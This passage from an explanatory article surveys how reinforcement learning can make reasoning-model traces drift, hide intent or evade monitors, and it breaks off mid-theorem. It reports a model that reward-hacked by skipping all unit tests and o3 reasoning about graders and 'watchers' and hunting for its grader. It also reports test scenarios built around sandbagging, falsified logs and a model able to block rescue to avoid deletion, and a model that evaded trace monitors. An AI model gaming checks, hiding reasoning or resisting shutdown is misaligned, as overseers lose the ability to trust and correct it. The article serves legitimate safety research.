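# Encoded, drifting and obfuscated chain-of-thought reasoning in trained reasoning models

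## Reasoning traces and the training that shapes them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called the chain of thought or reasoning trace, before its final answer. This began as a prompting technique. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that in 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and maths problems when prompted to think step by step. From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers trained models to write such text without that prompt. People now read traces, or use other models to read them, to find out what a model is doing.

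Monitoring reasoning traces depends on the text staying informative, and training can make it less so. In language drift, the trace's wording, grammar or word meanings move away from ordinary human usage until outsiders struggle to follow it. In obfuscation, the trace no longer includes what a monitor would penalise, but the behaviour continues. In hidden encoding, or steganography, innocent-looking text carries content that an ordinary reader cannot see. Researchers have observed drift and obfuscation in trained models. They predicted hidden encoding earlier, but so far they have seen it mainly in experiments designed to elicit it.

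### Why a model may need to write things down

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading systems, passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer builds on the one before, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can perform before it must produce a token. That token then joins the input, and the next pass can use it from the first layer. For example, a model that writes "45" halfway through a sum can use that number in every later step.

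*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a reasoning trace extends what a transformer can compute. A transformer's depth limits the number of serial steps it can perform without a trace, and writing out T steps raises that limit to T. Without a trace, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. With T steps of trace, it can compute anything that a Boolean circuit of T gates can. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. Shallow models could do modular addition without a trace, because it splits into parallel parts. The other three tasks (composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit) seem to require one step after another. On these, models without a trace either needed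 many layers or failed, while models with a trace succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that the benefit also depends on the trace's length. A trace that grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input length adds substantial power on sequential problems.

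These results mostly show what a transformer could compute, not whether trained models use their traces this way. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) offers some evidence that they do. In a small model working on two synthetic tasks, trace tokens stored intermediate values much as variables do in a program. Such text is load-bearing, meaning that removing or altering it changes the answer.

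The safety argument for reading traces starts from the externalized reasoning property, which Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The property has two parts: on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its trace as working memory, and by default humans can understand that trace. The first part follows from the architecture, but the second depends on the model's tendency to keep using words as people do after learning from an enormous amount of human writing. As Korbak and colleagues point out, nothing in the architecture stops the tokens from coming to mean something else.

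### One training update on a short sum

Most of the training at issue is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a method that replaces the usual reward model, a separate model that learns to predict human preferences, with a verification function. This program checks only the final result, not the reasoning trace, and gives a reward if the result is correct.

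The Chinese company DeepSeek documented a large run of this type in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero received two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting its reasoning and answer inside the proper tags. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and training compared them with one another.

A smaller invented case shows what the comparison does. The question is 17 + 28 + 35, and the model makes four attempts.

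| Attempt | Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 + 28 is 45. 45 + 35 is 80. | 80 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Marble. 17, 28, so 45. Marble, 35 more, 80. | 80 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 17 + 28 is 35. 35 + 35 is 70. | 70 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 17 + 28 is 45. 45 + 35 is 70. | 70 | 0 | −1 |

The last column holds the advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a correct attempt gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets −1. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make each token more likely in its context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, as *DRACO* (2026) describes for the same algorithm.

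Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove this in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* for any reward that arrives only at the end. In attempt B, both uses of "marble" receive +1, as "45" does. In attempt D, the correct first step receives −1 because of a later slip. Three attempts open with "17", and their advantages add up to −1, while the one that opens with "Marble" has +1. This update therefore makes the model slightly more likely to begin its sums with "Marble".

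Repetition corrects much of this. Attempts A and D match word for word until the final number, so their pushes on the shared words cancel, leaving a push towards "80" and away from "70", where the credit belongs. The same happens over many groups. If "Marble" has no bearing on success, attempts that contain it succeed at the average rate, and its pushes roughly cancel. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, argue more generally that rewarding outcomes alone implicitly favours effective reasoning strategies. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find inputs that a given string function would turn into a given output, rewarding only correct solutions. On problems like those in training, the model came to derive its solutions from the function's structure 85% of the time instead of guessing by brute force, though the share fell below half on three harder sets. Newer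 variants of the algorithm, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) surveys, assign credit by segment or by token and should give less of it to filler.

This training selects for text that helps produce the right answer, whether or not a person can read it. If "Marble" happened to help the model keep its place in a long calculation, training would reinforce it. If all four attempts succeeded, every advantage would be zero, so even the oddest trace would get no correction. The closest thing to a restraint in DeepSeek's recipe was a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek gave that penalty a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference changed as the model did. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and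 its traces became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

### Imitation holds the wording in place

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example texts, which may include reasoning traces. At each position, training raises the probability of the example's token, so it targets the wording itself. If the example reads "17 + 28 is 45. 45 + 35 is 80.", any probability the model gives to "Marble" at the start counts as error, whatever answer would have followed.

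DeepSeek deliberately skipped SFT for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model discovers. It restored SFT for the successor, R1, and collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that these included R1-Zero traces corrected by human annotators. A later round of SFT used about 600,000 reasoning examples generated by the partly trained model. SFT can make traces only as readable as the examples, and it doesn't guarantee that a readable trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Any later RLVR starts from the wording of the examples but can move the model away from it.

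### Reward hacking and monitors

A model can pass an automatic check without doing the task the check is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that was given a partly written code repository and told to make all unit tests pass. Unit tests are small programs that check whether pieces of the code work. The model added a setup function that skipped every test and left the missing code unwritten. It described the plan openly in its reasoning trace, which included the remark "This should skip all tests."

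The hack is easy to spot in that trace. A monitor is a person or model that reads traces, actions or both and flags misbehaviour. Here, OpenAI prompted another of its models, GPT-4o, to act as the monitor. It caught far more hacks when it could read the trace than when it saw only the actions. The gap is likely to widen as the work grows, because a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code is harder to find than a sentence in the trace that proposes planting it.

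*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the trace. An honest trace in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that cannot read French. The paper looks at how often the monitor flags cases that have the property and how often it leaves the other cases unflagged, and multiplies the two rates to get a score. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute because models misbehave at different rates, and accuracy would change with the rate.

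Monitorability is weaker than faithfulness, which requires the trace to match the model's internal computation. A trace can omit most of that computation and still let a monitor predict the one property it is checking for.

### Readable, load-bearing, revealing

It is easy to confuse three questions about a trace: whether a reader can follow it, whether it affects the model's output, and whether it reveals what matters. An invented trace for each question shows how their answers can differ.

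Suppose a model's trace for the sum above is "lantern 45, lantern 35 shut, 80", and deleting "45" makes the model get the sum wrong. The text is load-bearing, but its legibility is poor because an outside reader can't easily follow it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose rating legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), regardless of whether the reasoning is correct. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also scores legibility, and keeps it separate from coverage, which is roughly the share of the needed reasoning that the trace contains.

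Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and its trace reads "Sydney is larger, but the government sits in Canberra." The trace is true and easy to follow, but a model that knows the capital would give the same answer without it. Real traces contain a fair amount of such text. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had minimal causal effect on their answers to maths questions. It also reports work from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable trace, so the extra tokens helped regardless of their content. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls traces "mumblings" on such grounds. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and holds that the models reason as a human would. Much of the sceptical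 evidence comes from smaller open models, and the researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that it may not apply to the newest systems.

The third trace answers a multiple-choice question about the weight of 40 crates at 2.5 kg each: "2.5 kg, call it 3. 40 crates make 120 kg. Option B." The trace is legible and load-bearing, since using 2.5 instead of 3 would give 100 kg, option A. Suppose the prompt mentioned that the user's boss expects B, and that the model does not round without this remark. A monitor looking for the boss's influence would find only arithmetic in the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures of this type in experiments, in which the model needed its trace to reach the answer but the trace left out a key factor behind it.

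Drift first makes a reasoning trace harder to read. Obfuscation can leave the trace readable while removing the part that matters. With hidden encoding, a trace could be easy to follow and the model could rely on it to reach its answer, but the reader would still misunderstand how the model was using the text.

### Why developers value readable traces and thought them fragile

Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect reasoning traces to be useful for monitoring. The first is necessity. The gravest harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of a company's control, probably take long planning, which the model has to write out. The second is propensity. Models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. This helps a monitor, but a benign trace proves little if the model could have done the malign reasoning without writing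 it down.

Developers train a model's answers to look helpful and harmless. Pure RLVR, which rewards only outcomes, doesn't train the reasoning trace this way, so the trace can contain things that would lose reward in the answer, including an intent to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the trace to a private workspace.

The position paper warns that, because of the same freedom, scaling up outcome-based training might move traces away from legible English. Earlier methods drew nearly all their training signal from text that humans had written or judged, but heavy outcome-based training does not. The paper also raises concerns about new architectures that reason in internal states and write little or nothing, and about direct or indirect pressure on the trace from other parts of training.

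Training puts direct pressure on a reasoning trace when it scores the trace or teaches the model to imitate example traces. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with SFT examples, a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, and a harmlessness reward that covered the reasoning as well as the answer. Pressure is indirect when a reward on something else affects the trace. DeepSeek applied its helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but the same parameters produce both texts, so a habit rewarded in one may spread to the other. Korbak and colleagues also describe a slower route. If developers use a monitor to find and patch exploitable environments, then over several training runs they may end up favouring models whose hacks the monitor misses. Direct pressure can make traces readable or steer reasoning somewhere safer, and Korbak and colleagues'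 position paper does not rule it out. But OpenAI recommends against strong direct pressure on traces, because it found that a model under such pressure kept cheating and hid its intent.

By January 2026, concern about losing chain-of-thought monitorability was close to an industry position. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' joint body, called this window into AI reasoning fragile in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) and recommended measuring it. In December 2025, OpenAI had reported that two of its frontier reinforcement-learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability. But in September 2026, as Davies and Bearman record, the company disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind has since described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. OpenAI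 also said that Astra can do many more tasks without a reasoning trace, so some of the loss may come from reasoning that is not written down rather than from written reasoning becoming harder to read.

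## What language drift looks like in reasoning traces

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turn language drift, the movement of a trace away from ordinary human usage, into a quantity. They start from two probability distributions. One, P, covers what people would write in response to a prompt x, reasoning and answer together. The other, π, covers what the model writes. Drift is then

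LD(π) = E[ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

where E is the average over prompts and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions.

Suppose people call whatever marks their work the "grader" 90% of the time and the "watchers" 10% of the time. A model that uses the words in the same proportions has a drift of 0. A model that reverses the proportions has a drift of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the model writes "grader" only 0.1% of the time, drift rises to about 5.9, and it grows without limit as the model's use of "grader" approaches zero.

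Because P covers answers as well as traces, drift can increase while the wording of the traces stays the same. Sullivan and Koller give the example of a problem that people usually get wrong. They argue that if a model writes the usual faulty reasoning and then gives the right answer, the interpretation of that reasoning must have drifted. This doesn't quite follow, because the model may have found the answer without relying on the trace.

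Nobody can compute P in practice, and Sullivan and Koller don't try to. Researchers who study real traces count something narrower, such as characters in a foreign script, words that are rare elsewhere, or the things a particular word refers to. Each count detects one form of drift and misses others.

### Four forms of drift

The easiest form to notice is language mixing, a switch of language partway through a trace. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, has used 至少, Chinese for "at least", in the middle of English reasoning. Sullivan and Koller doubt that this always counts as drift, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence. A reader can still recover most of the meaning with a dictionary or a translation model.

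Clipped shorthand drops articles, verbs and connecting words. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, published an example in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the test scenario, an executive named Kyle is about to delete the model but is trapped in a life-threatening situation, and the model is able to cancel the emergency services. Its trace includes "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops. But immediate human safety priority?" Most readers can fill that in. The trace later continues "For US interest maybe not necessarily but ethically", which is harder, because the missing words are the ones that would tell a reader what the model is weighing up. (The model did not cancel the emergency services in any of its ten runs.)

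Some traces contain repeated words with no evident function. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, produced strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which are ungrammatical and have no apparent connection to the task. A reader can skip such text if it has no function, and experiments that remove it can help show whether it has one.

In semantic drift, a familiar word comes to mean something else. Sullivan and Koller give a small example from a model they trained with RLVR on school maths problems. Its trace refers to the cost of a dog, which the problem never gave, when the calculation requires the cost of grooming the dog. A reader can find the right meaning by checking the problem, but in a long trace about an open-ended task there may be nothing to check against.

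Semantic drift harms a reader most because a sentence can look normal even when a word in it has changed meaning, whereas a line of Chinese, a missing verb or a string of "disclaim" is easy to notice. For example, a model that runs a warehouse might write "the watchers will check the log tonight" in its trace. A reader would take the watchers to be the night staff. If the model had come to use the word for whoever scores its work, the reader would miss that it was adjusting its behaviour to its evaluators. An automated monitor that searches for words like "grader" and "test" would miss it too.

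Real traces often combine these forms, which aren't sharply distinct. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max traces include a concern that some stored programs "may be invalid due to banned crates or code illusions". Crates are packages of code in the programming language Rust. o3 repeated the word "illusions" for no apparent purpose, but here it seems to mean some kind of code defect. METR reads the passage as a remark about a potentially invalid solution.

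### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero's switching between English and Chinese is the early, well-known case of language mixing. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes it to the base model's training data, which was multilingual but mostly English and Chinese. DeepSeek saw mixing again while training the successor, R1, particularly when the training prompts were in several languages.

Under R1's reward for keeping to the target language, a 200-word English trace with ten Chinese words in it would score 0.95. DeepSeek tested the reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency fell gradually during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model did about as well at maths either way, but slightly worse at coding with the reward.

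The comparison shows that language mixing can increase during reinforcement learning, and that a reward applied directly to the trace can limit it with a small loss in performance. We can learn little from it about other forms of drift, because the reward only measures which language each word belongs to. The phrase "disclaim disclaim illusions" would get the full reward for English, as would a trace in which every noun had changed its meaning.

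### The changing vocabulary of OpenAI's o3

The best evidence of semantic drift in a large production model comes from OpenAI. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. They were studying metagaming, their term for reasoning about rewards, graders or oversight that lie outside the task's scenario.

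They looked at successive checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, in test scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Their vocabulary analysis covers five of these:

- a job in which the model records values above a required threshold and could falsify the log
- a software task that is impossible to complete, where the model could claim success
- a quiz on which a high score would stop the model's deployment
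- a survey that the model answers privately before giving a safety board a copy, which it could alter
- a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other

Metagaming increased during training. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in the log scenario the share of traces with metagaming rose steadily while the traces stayed roughly the same length. The vocabulary also changed, with "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" seeming increasingly to refer to oversight and scoring outside the scenario.

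To measure this, Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked how often those three words and "reward" appeared across checkpoints, and how often each referred to something outside the story. In the log scenario, for example, "watchers" could mean inspectors who visit the plant, who are part of the story, or whoever is grading the model, who is outside it. Early in training, the model rarely used any of the four words. Later it used them more, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story. The second change matters more for semantic drift, since a word can become more frequent without changing its meaning.

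OpenAI's researchers found the odder words by comparing how often each word appeared in traces with how often it appeared in general web text, and picking out the extreme outliers. This works very well for "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow". On a set of graduate-level science questions, "overshadow" appeared in o3's traces as much as 60,000 times as often as on the web. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" took extensive manual review to spot, probably because a frequency count measures how often a word occurs, not what it refers to. "Scoreboard" also looks natural in a trace about a game with points, so a person skimming has no reason to stop at it.

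The model that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied seems to use "Redwood", from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, much as people call any vacuum cleaner a hoover. Across the five scenarios the word appeared more often than "OpenAI", and in at least one of them it appeared about once every 3,000 tokens. Its uses varied but generally had something to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. METR had noted that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was in an evaluation but attributed the evaluation to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not have been a mistake about the source. METR had no way of knowing about the broader usage and reasonably took "Redwood" for a name.

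The meanings of more ordinary words also loosened. In some traces o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and in one it referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". Schoen and Nitishinskaya therefore found it hard to answer apparently simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in an alignment test. A monitor trying to answer that question would have the same trouble, even though every word in the trace is English.

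These findings may not generalize. All five scenarios are alignment tests, where oversight is an obvious thing to reason about, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya chose them for technical reasons, not as a representative sample. Someone also has to judge what "watchers" refers to from a trace that is already hard to follow. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming also increased in more recent training runs, but their detailed vocabulary counts come from o3's run. Still, o3 sometimes acted on this reasoning by searching its environment for the grader it assumed was there, which supports the view that its talk of grading referred to something.

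### GPT-5 and later models

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and METR's evaluation of it included an excerpt that people have often reproduced. The excerpt has lines such as "Ear illusions." and "But forging above", and in several places a stray pair of quotation marks appears where a word should be. Plain remarks like "Now final code steps" appear in between. METR presented the excerpt as cherry-picked, so it is an example of how odd the traces can get rather than a representative sample. It uses "illusions" and "overshadow", as o3's traces did, but the stray quotation marks seem to be new.

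In November 2025 METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning from two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It again found several instances of what it calls "non-standard language". METR saw limited evidence that these were less frequent than in GPT-5, but considered the sample too small to be confident. Overall, METR thought the traces seemed similar in character to GPT-5's.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured language mixing in the reasoning of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model from February 2026. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, that is about 55 tokens, compared with one or two for GPT-5.

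This is a large relative increase from a very low base, and more than 99% of the tokens were still in Latin script. Apollo reports that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for the English ones, so a reader who translated them would usually recover the sentence. But they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, which tend to be hard to follow already. The count would miss Spanish or French words, which also use Latin script, and it cannot detect changes in meaning.

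For models from mid-2026 onwards, there is more public information about monitorability than about wording. Sullivan and Koller wrote in October 2026 that frontier models have shown increasing language drift. Their examples include METR's excerpt from GPT-5, which was over a year old by then, and a sample of "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's Claude models. The sample reads "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", meaning that only owners can merge. It is a fair example of clipped jargon, but it comes from a tool for translating Claude's prose into plain English, not from a study of traces. These examples show that strange usage exists in several models, but not whether it is growing.

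GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, has raised the concern that some reasoning may be missing from the trace, which would be a different problem from language drift. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses recurrent depth, a design that passes internal states through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes a token, and that part of its reasoning is therefore not in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information, which broke the story, of causing undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design. OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra could evade trace monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when researchers instructed it to, but this finding also concerns what a trace reveals rather than its vocabulary.

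One second-hand report bears on Astra's wording. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra* says the organisation ARC Prize saw the model write compact symbolic notes about rules, game states and plans while it played ARC Prize's benchmark games. Such notes can be more precise than English, as algebra is. They would count as clipped shorthand, but would hinder only a reader who could not work out what the symbols meant.

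### The dispute over prevalence

Most developers of closed models do not publish raw traces, so outsiders know them mainly through excerpts and summaries. The strangest known traces come from these models, and few people can examine them. Evaluators sometimes get more access. METR (2026) could read the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR had access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a similar agreement. Anyone can run open models and read as many of their traces as they like, so the largest body of readable traces comes from those models.

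Several independent researchers consider o3 an outlier. They have read many traces, in one case hundreds, from open models such as DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and found mostly ordinary English with some clipped notes and the odd foreign word. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably received more reinforcement learning, so neither capability nor the amount of training seems enough to produce o3's style. The researchers suspect that something particular to OpenAI's training went wrong. One of them proposes that later OpenAI models inherited the style because they were trained on o3's traces. If that is right, the odd words in o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are one piece of evidence rather than three. The researchers also regard the use of "watchers" for a grader as ordinary jargon, far from a new language.

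Schoen, the lead author of the metagaming post, disagrees. He holds that outcome-based training produces semantic drift unless something counters it. By this he means that word meanings shift far enough to mislead a reader, not that models invent whole languages. He considers readable traces from other developers weak evidence against this, because most of those developers may have trained on their traces, directly or indirectly. DeepSeek is known to have done so with R1. Outsiders don't know what pressure the traces of models such as Gemini and Grok were under, so he would not count them as evidence for either side. He describes the traces of some newer GPT-5 models as much closer to the prose of a helpful assistant, which he thinks should make people suspect training pressure on the trace.

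Part of the disagreement was about whether the published examples were typical. One sceptic had guessed that outsiders were seeing about the strangest trace in a thousand. He withdrew this after others pointed to word counts showing that the odd vocabulary is very common in o3, and more common on science questions than in alignment tests. He still questioned how much can be inferred from the excerpts that OpenAI and METR chose to publish.

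The sceptics' better objection is that no observation of a finished model could refute Schoen's position if strange traces are evidence of drift and readable traces are evidence of hidden pressure. They also argue against treating readability as a sign of pressure, because pressure does not reliably produce readable text. OpenAI's later safety training included examples of reasoning for o3 to imitate, and by Schoen's account the strings of "disclaim" and "illusions" came largely from that stage, while the changes in meaning were already there before it. Repetition therefore needs to be distinguished from semantic drift, since someone who judges Schoen's claim by the repeated words in the finished o3 may be looking at the wrong evidence.

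R1-Zero comes closest to a fair test because DeepSeek published its training recipe, which had no imitation stage and no language reward. Its traces became hard to read, as Schoen would expect. The sceptics answer that R1-Zero's traces were still far more readable than o3's, even those from before o3's safety training. Both observations can be true, and together they suggest that outcome-based training pushes traces away from ordinary usage, but by very different amounts in different runs. A 2025 study by Jose scored the legibility of 14 models, but it has not settled the matter because some of the sceptics could not reproduce its worst results for open models.

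OpenAI has described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. That reasoning could still contain a good deal of semantic drift, because a monitor can succeed at most of its tasks while misreading the few words whose meanings have changed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya published counts of what particular words refer to at successive points in o3's training, but no developer has published such counts for another large model. Without them, the prevalence of semantic drift remains uncertain even when hundreds of traces look like ordinary English, because readers are less likely to notice this form of drift than any other.

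## Why reasoning traces drift

One explanation for drift is that outcome-based training permits it. The reward depends on the final result, so nothing in it stops the wording of the trace from changing. A stronger claim is that training rewards drift, because a model with stranger traces gets more answers right.

If training only permits drift, a developer can keep traces readable with some readable examples or a small penalty and lose almost no performance. But if training rewards drift, keeping them readable lowers performance, and companies that compete on performance will be tempted to give up readability. There is good evidence that training permits drift but little evidence that it rewards drift, and a recent theorem that seems to establish the stronger claim does not actually do so.

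### Candidate causes

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) proposes six causes of strange traces, along with evidence that might distinguish them. Much of the early speculation had quickly settled on one or two causes, but several can operate together.

| Cause | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A better language | Altered wording helps the model reason, so training reinforces it | Removing the odd words hurts performance a great deal, and their frequencies follow the same statistical law as words in human languages |
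| By-product | Odd words happen to accompany good reasoning, and training reinforces both | Removing them costs little or nothing |
| Context refresh | A stretch of filler breaks the model out of a repetitive line of thought | Odd text comes in large blocks, removing it hurts somewhat, and models with tools produce less of it |
| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from readers | Odd text is more common where someone is likely to be checking |
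| Wandering | Nothing holds the wording in place, so it changes at random | A penalty on non-human language costs nothing |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines that work well separately interfere with each other | Odd text appears on unusual questions and does not increase much over training |

Training would reward the odd text for helping with the task only if the text were a better language or a way to refresh the context. 1a3orn observes that most hypotheses about strange traces explain the text as useful to the task, and is most confident that the other hypotheses deserve more attention.

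The evidence so far counts against deliberate obfuscation. On a set of science questions, the word "marinade" appeared in o3's traces 8,344 times as often as in ordinary human text. In alignment tests, where a model has more reason to expect a suspicious reader, the figure was lower, at 6,943 times. 1a3orn also sees no easy way for a model to learn to hide its reasoning unless developers adjust its behaviour based on what the trace contains. However, word frequencies can't show whether a model is leaving out its intentions, which it can do in ordinary English.

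One o3 trace could be an example of context refresh. The model repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then answered the question. If such a breakdown makes the model more likely to try a new approach, and the new approach succeeds, training will reinforce the breakdown. But the trace fits the by-product explanation equally well. A model that falls into a loop has to leave it before it can answer, so every successful attempt with a loop in it will also contain a recovery.

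Training can reinforce an odd word because it happened to appear in a successful attempt, even if it didn't help. The word is then a by-product, or what biologists call a spandrel, a feature that arises as a side effect of something else. 1a3orn compares such by-products to the lucky socks of an athlete who happened to wear them on winning days.

As with "Marble" in the earlier sum, the pushes on a useless word roughly cancel over many updates. Random pushes can still make the word much more common by chance, but they fade once almost every attempt contains it, because there is little left to compare. Similarly, a gene variant that makes no difference to survival can spread through a small population by luck and then stay. On this view, by-products and wandering share a mechanism, which can entrench one useless phrase or slowly shift a whole vocabulary.

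Some evidence from outside OpenAI is consistent with this explanation. A comment under 1a3orn's post quotes Meta's report on its Code World Model, according to which gibberish usually lowers the reward and declines early in reinforcement learning, but "can increase later when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially on software-engineering tasks. If gibberish usually lowers the reward, it is hard to argue that it increases later because it is a better language. One would also expect long coding tasks to reinforce gibberish by accident, because a single reward at the end covers thousands of tokens.

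Semantic drift can arise the same way. OpenAI's study of o3 suggests that heavy reinforcement learning may favour reasoning about graders and oversight, since working out what a grader will check can help a model score well. But the model would score equally well whether it called the grader "the grader" or "the watchers", so training could reward the reasoning without favouring either word.

Two further explanations came up in later debate. What looks like a new language may be human shorthand that the model learned from people's notes. Models may also pick up odd wording when developers train them on earlier models' traces.

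### What the theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller gave the two claims a mathematical form in October 2026. Written out for a single prompt x, the Kullback–Leibler divergence in their measure of drift, LD(π), compares human language P with the model π:

D_KL(P ‖ π) = Σ P(z, y | x) · ln[ P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ]

The sum runs over every possible trace z and answer y. For each pair, the logarithm compares how likely people are to write it with how likely the model is. P weights the result, so the pairs people are most likely to write get the most weight. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

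Sullivan and Koller treat an RLVR run as any sequence of checkpoints in which the expected reward never falls. Their first theorem is that, from any starting model, such runs have no upper limit on drift:

sup LD(πₙ) = ∞

The proof constructs a training run in which, for each prompt, the trace that people are least likely to write is paired with the best answer. Checkpoint n produces this output with probability n/(n + 1) and otherwise behaves like the starting model. The reward never falls, because the added output always gets the highest possible reward. But everything else that people might write becomes rarer. At n = 999, the model produces it a thousand times less often than at the start, which adds about ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, of drift. The drift grows without limit as n increases.

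An SFT run, in the same framework, is a sequence in which the cross-entropy with the example distribution D never rises. Cross-entropy is the loss that SFT minimises:

CE(D, π) = −Σ D(z, y | x) · ln π(z, y | x)

The second theorem is that every SFT run has a finite number γ such that LD(πₙ) ≤ γ at every checkpoint. Sullivan and Koller assume that D gives every possible text at least some probability. If the model's probability for any text fell towards zero, the logarithm would diverge and the loss would rise, which the definition forbids. The model's probability for anything that people write therefore cannot approach zero.

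The bound γ is finite but not necessarily small. It depends on the starting model and on how far the examples are from human language, so SFT on strange examples can produce a strange model. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular SFT run may drift further than a particular RLVR run on the same task.

The two theorems make the weaker claim precise. Rewarding only outcomes does not constrain the trace, while imitation keeps it close to the examples. The theorems don't show how training will change the trace in practice. The proof uses a hypothetical run that selects the trace people are least likely to write, which no real optimiser would do. Sullivan and Koller say explicitly that RLVR does not in itself cause drift, and they cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the starting model. Some training recipes also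 penalise movement away from a reference model, and the first theorem does not include that penalty.

The drift measure also captures lost variety, not only strangeness, so unbounded drift need not mean unreadable traces. The proof would still work if the added trace were ordinary English. A model that gave the same flawless textbook solution every time would have infinite drift, because it would never produce the many other things people might write.

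### Does limiting drift limit reward?

The third theorem addresses the stronger claim. Let B(ε) be the set of all models whose drift is at most ε, and let R(π) be a model's expected reward. Then for every ε there is a larger limit δ such that

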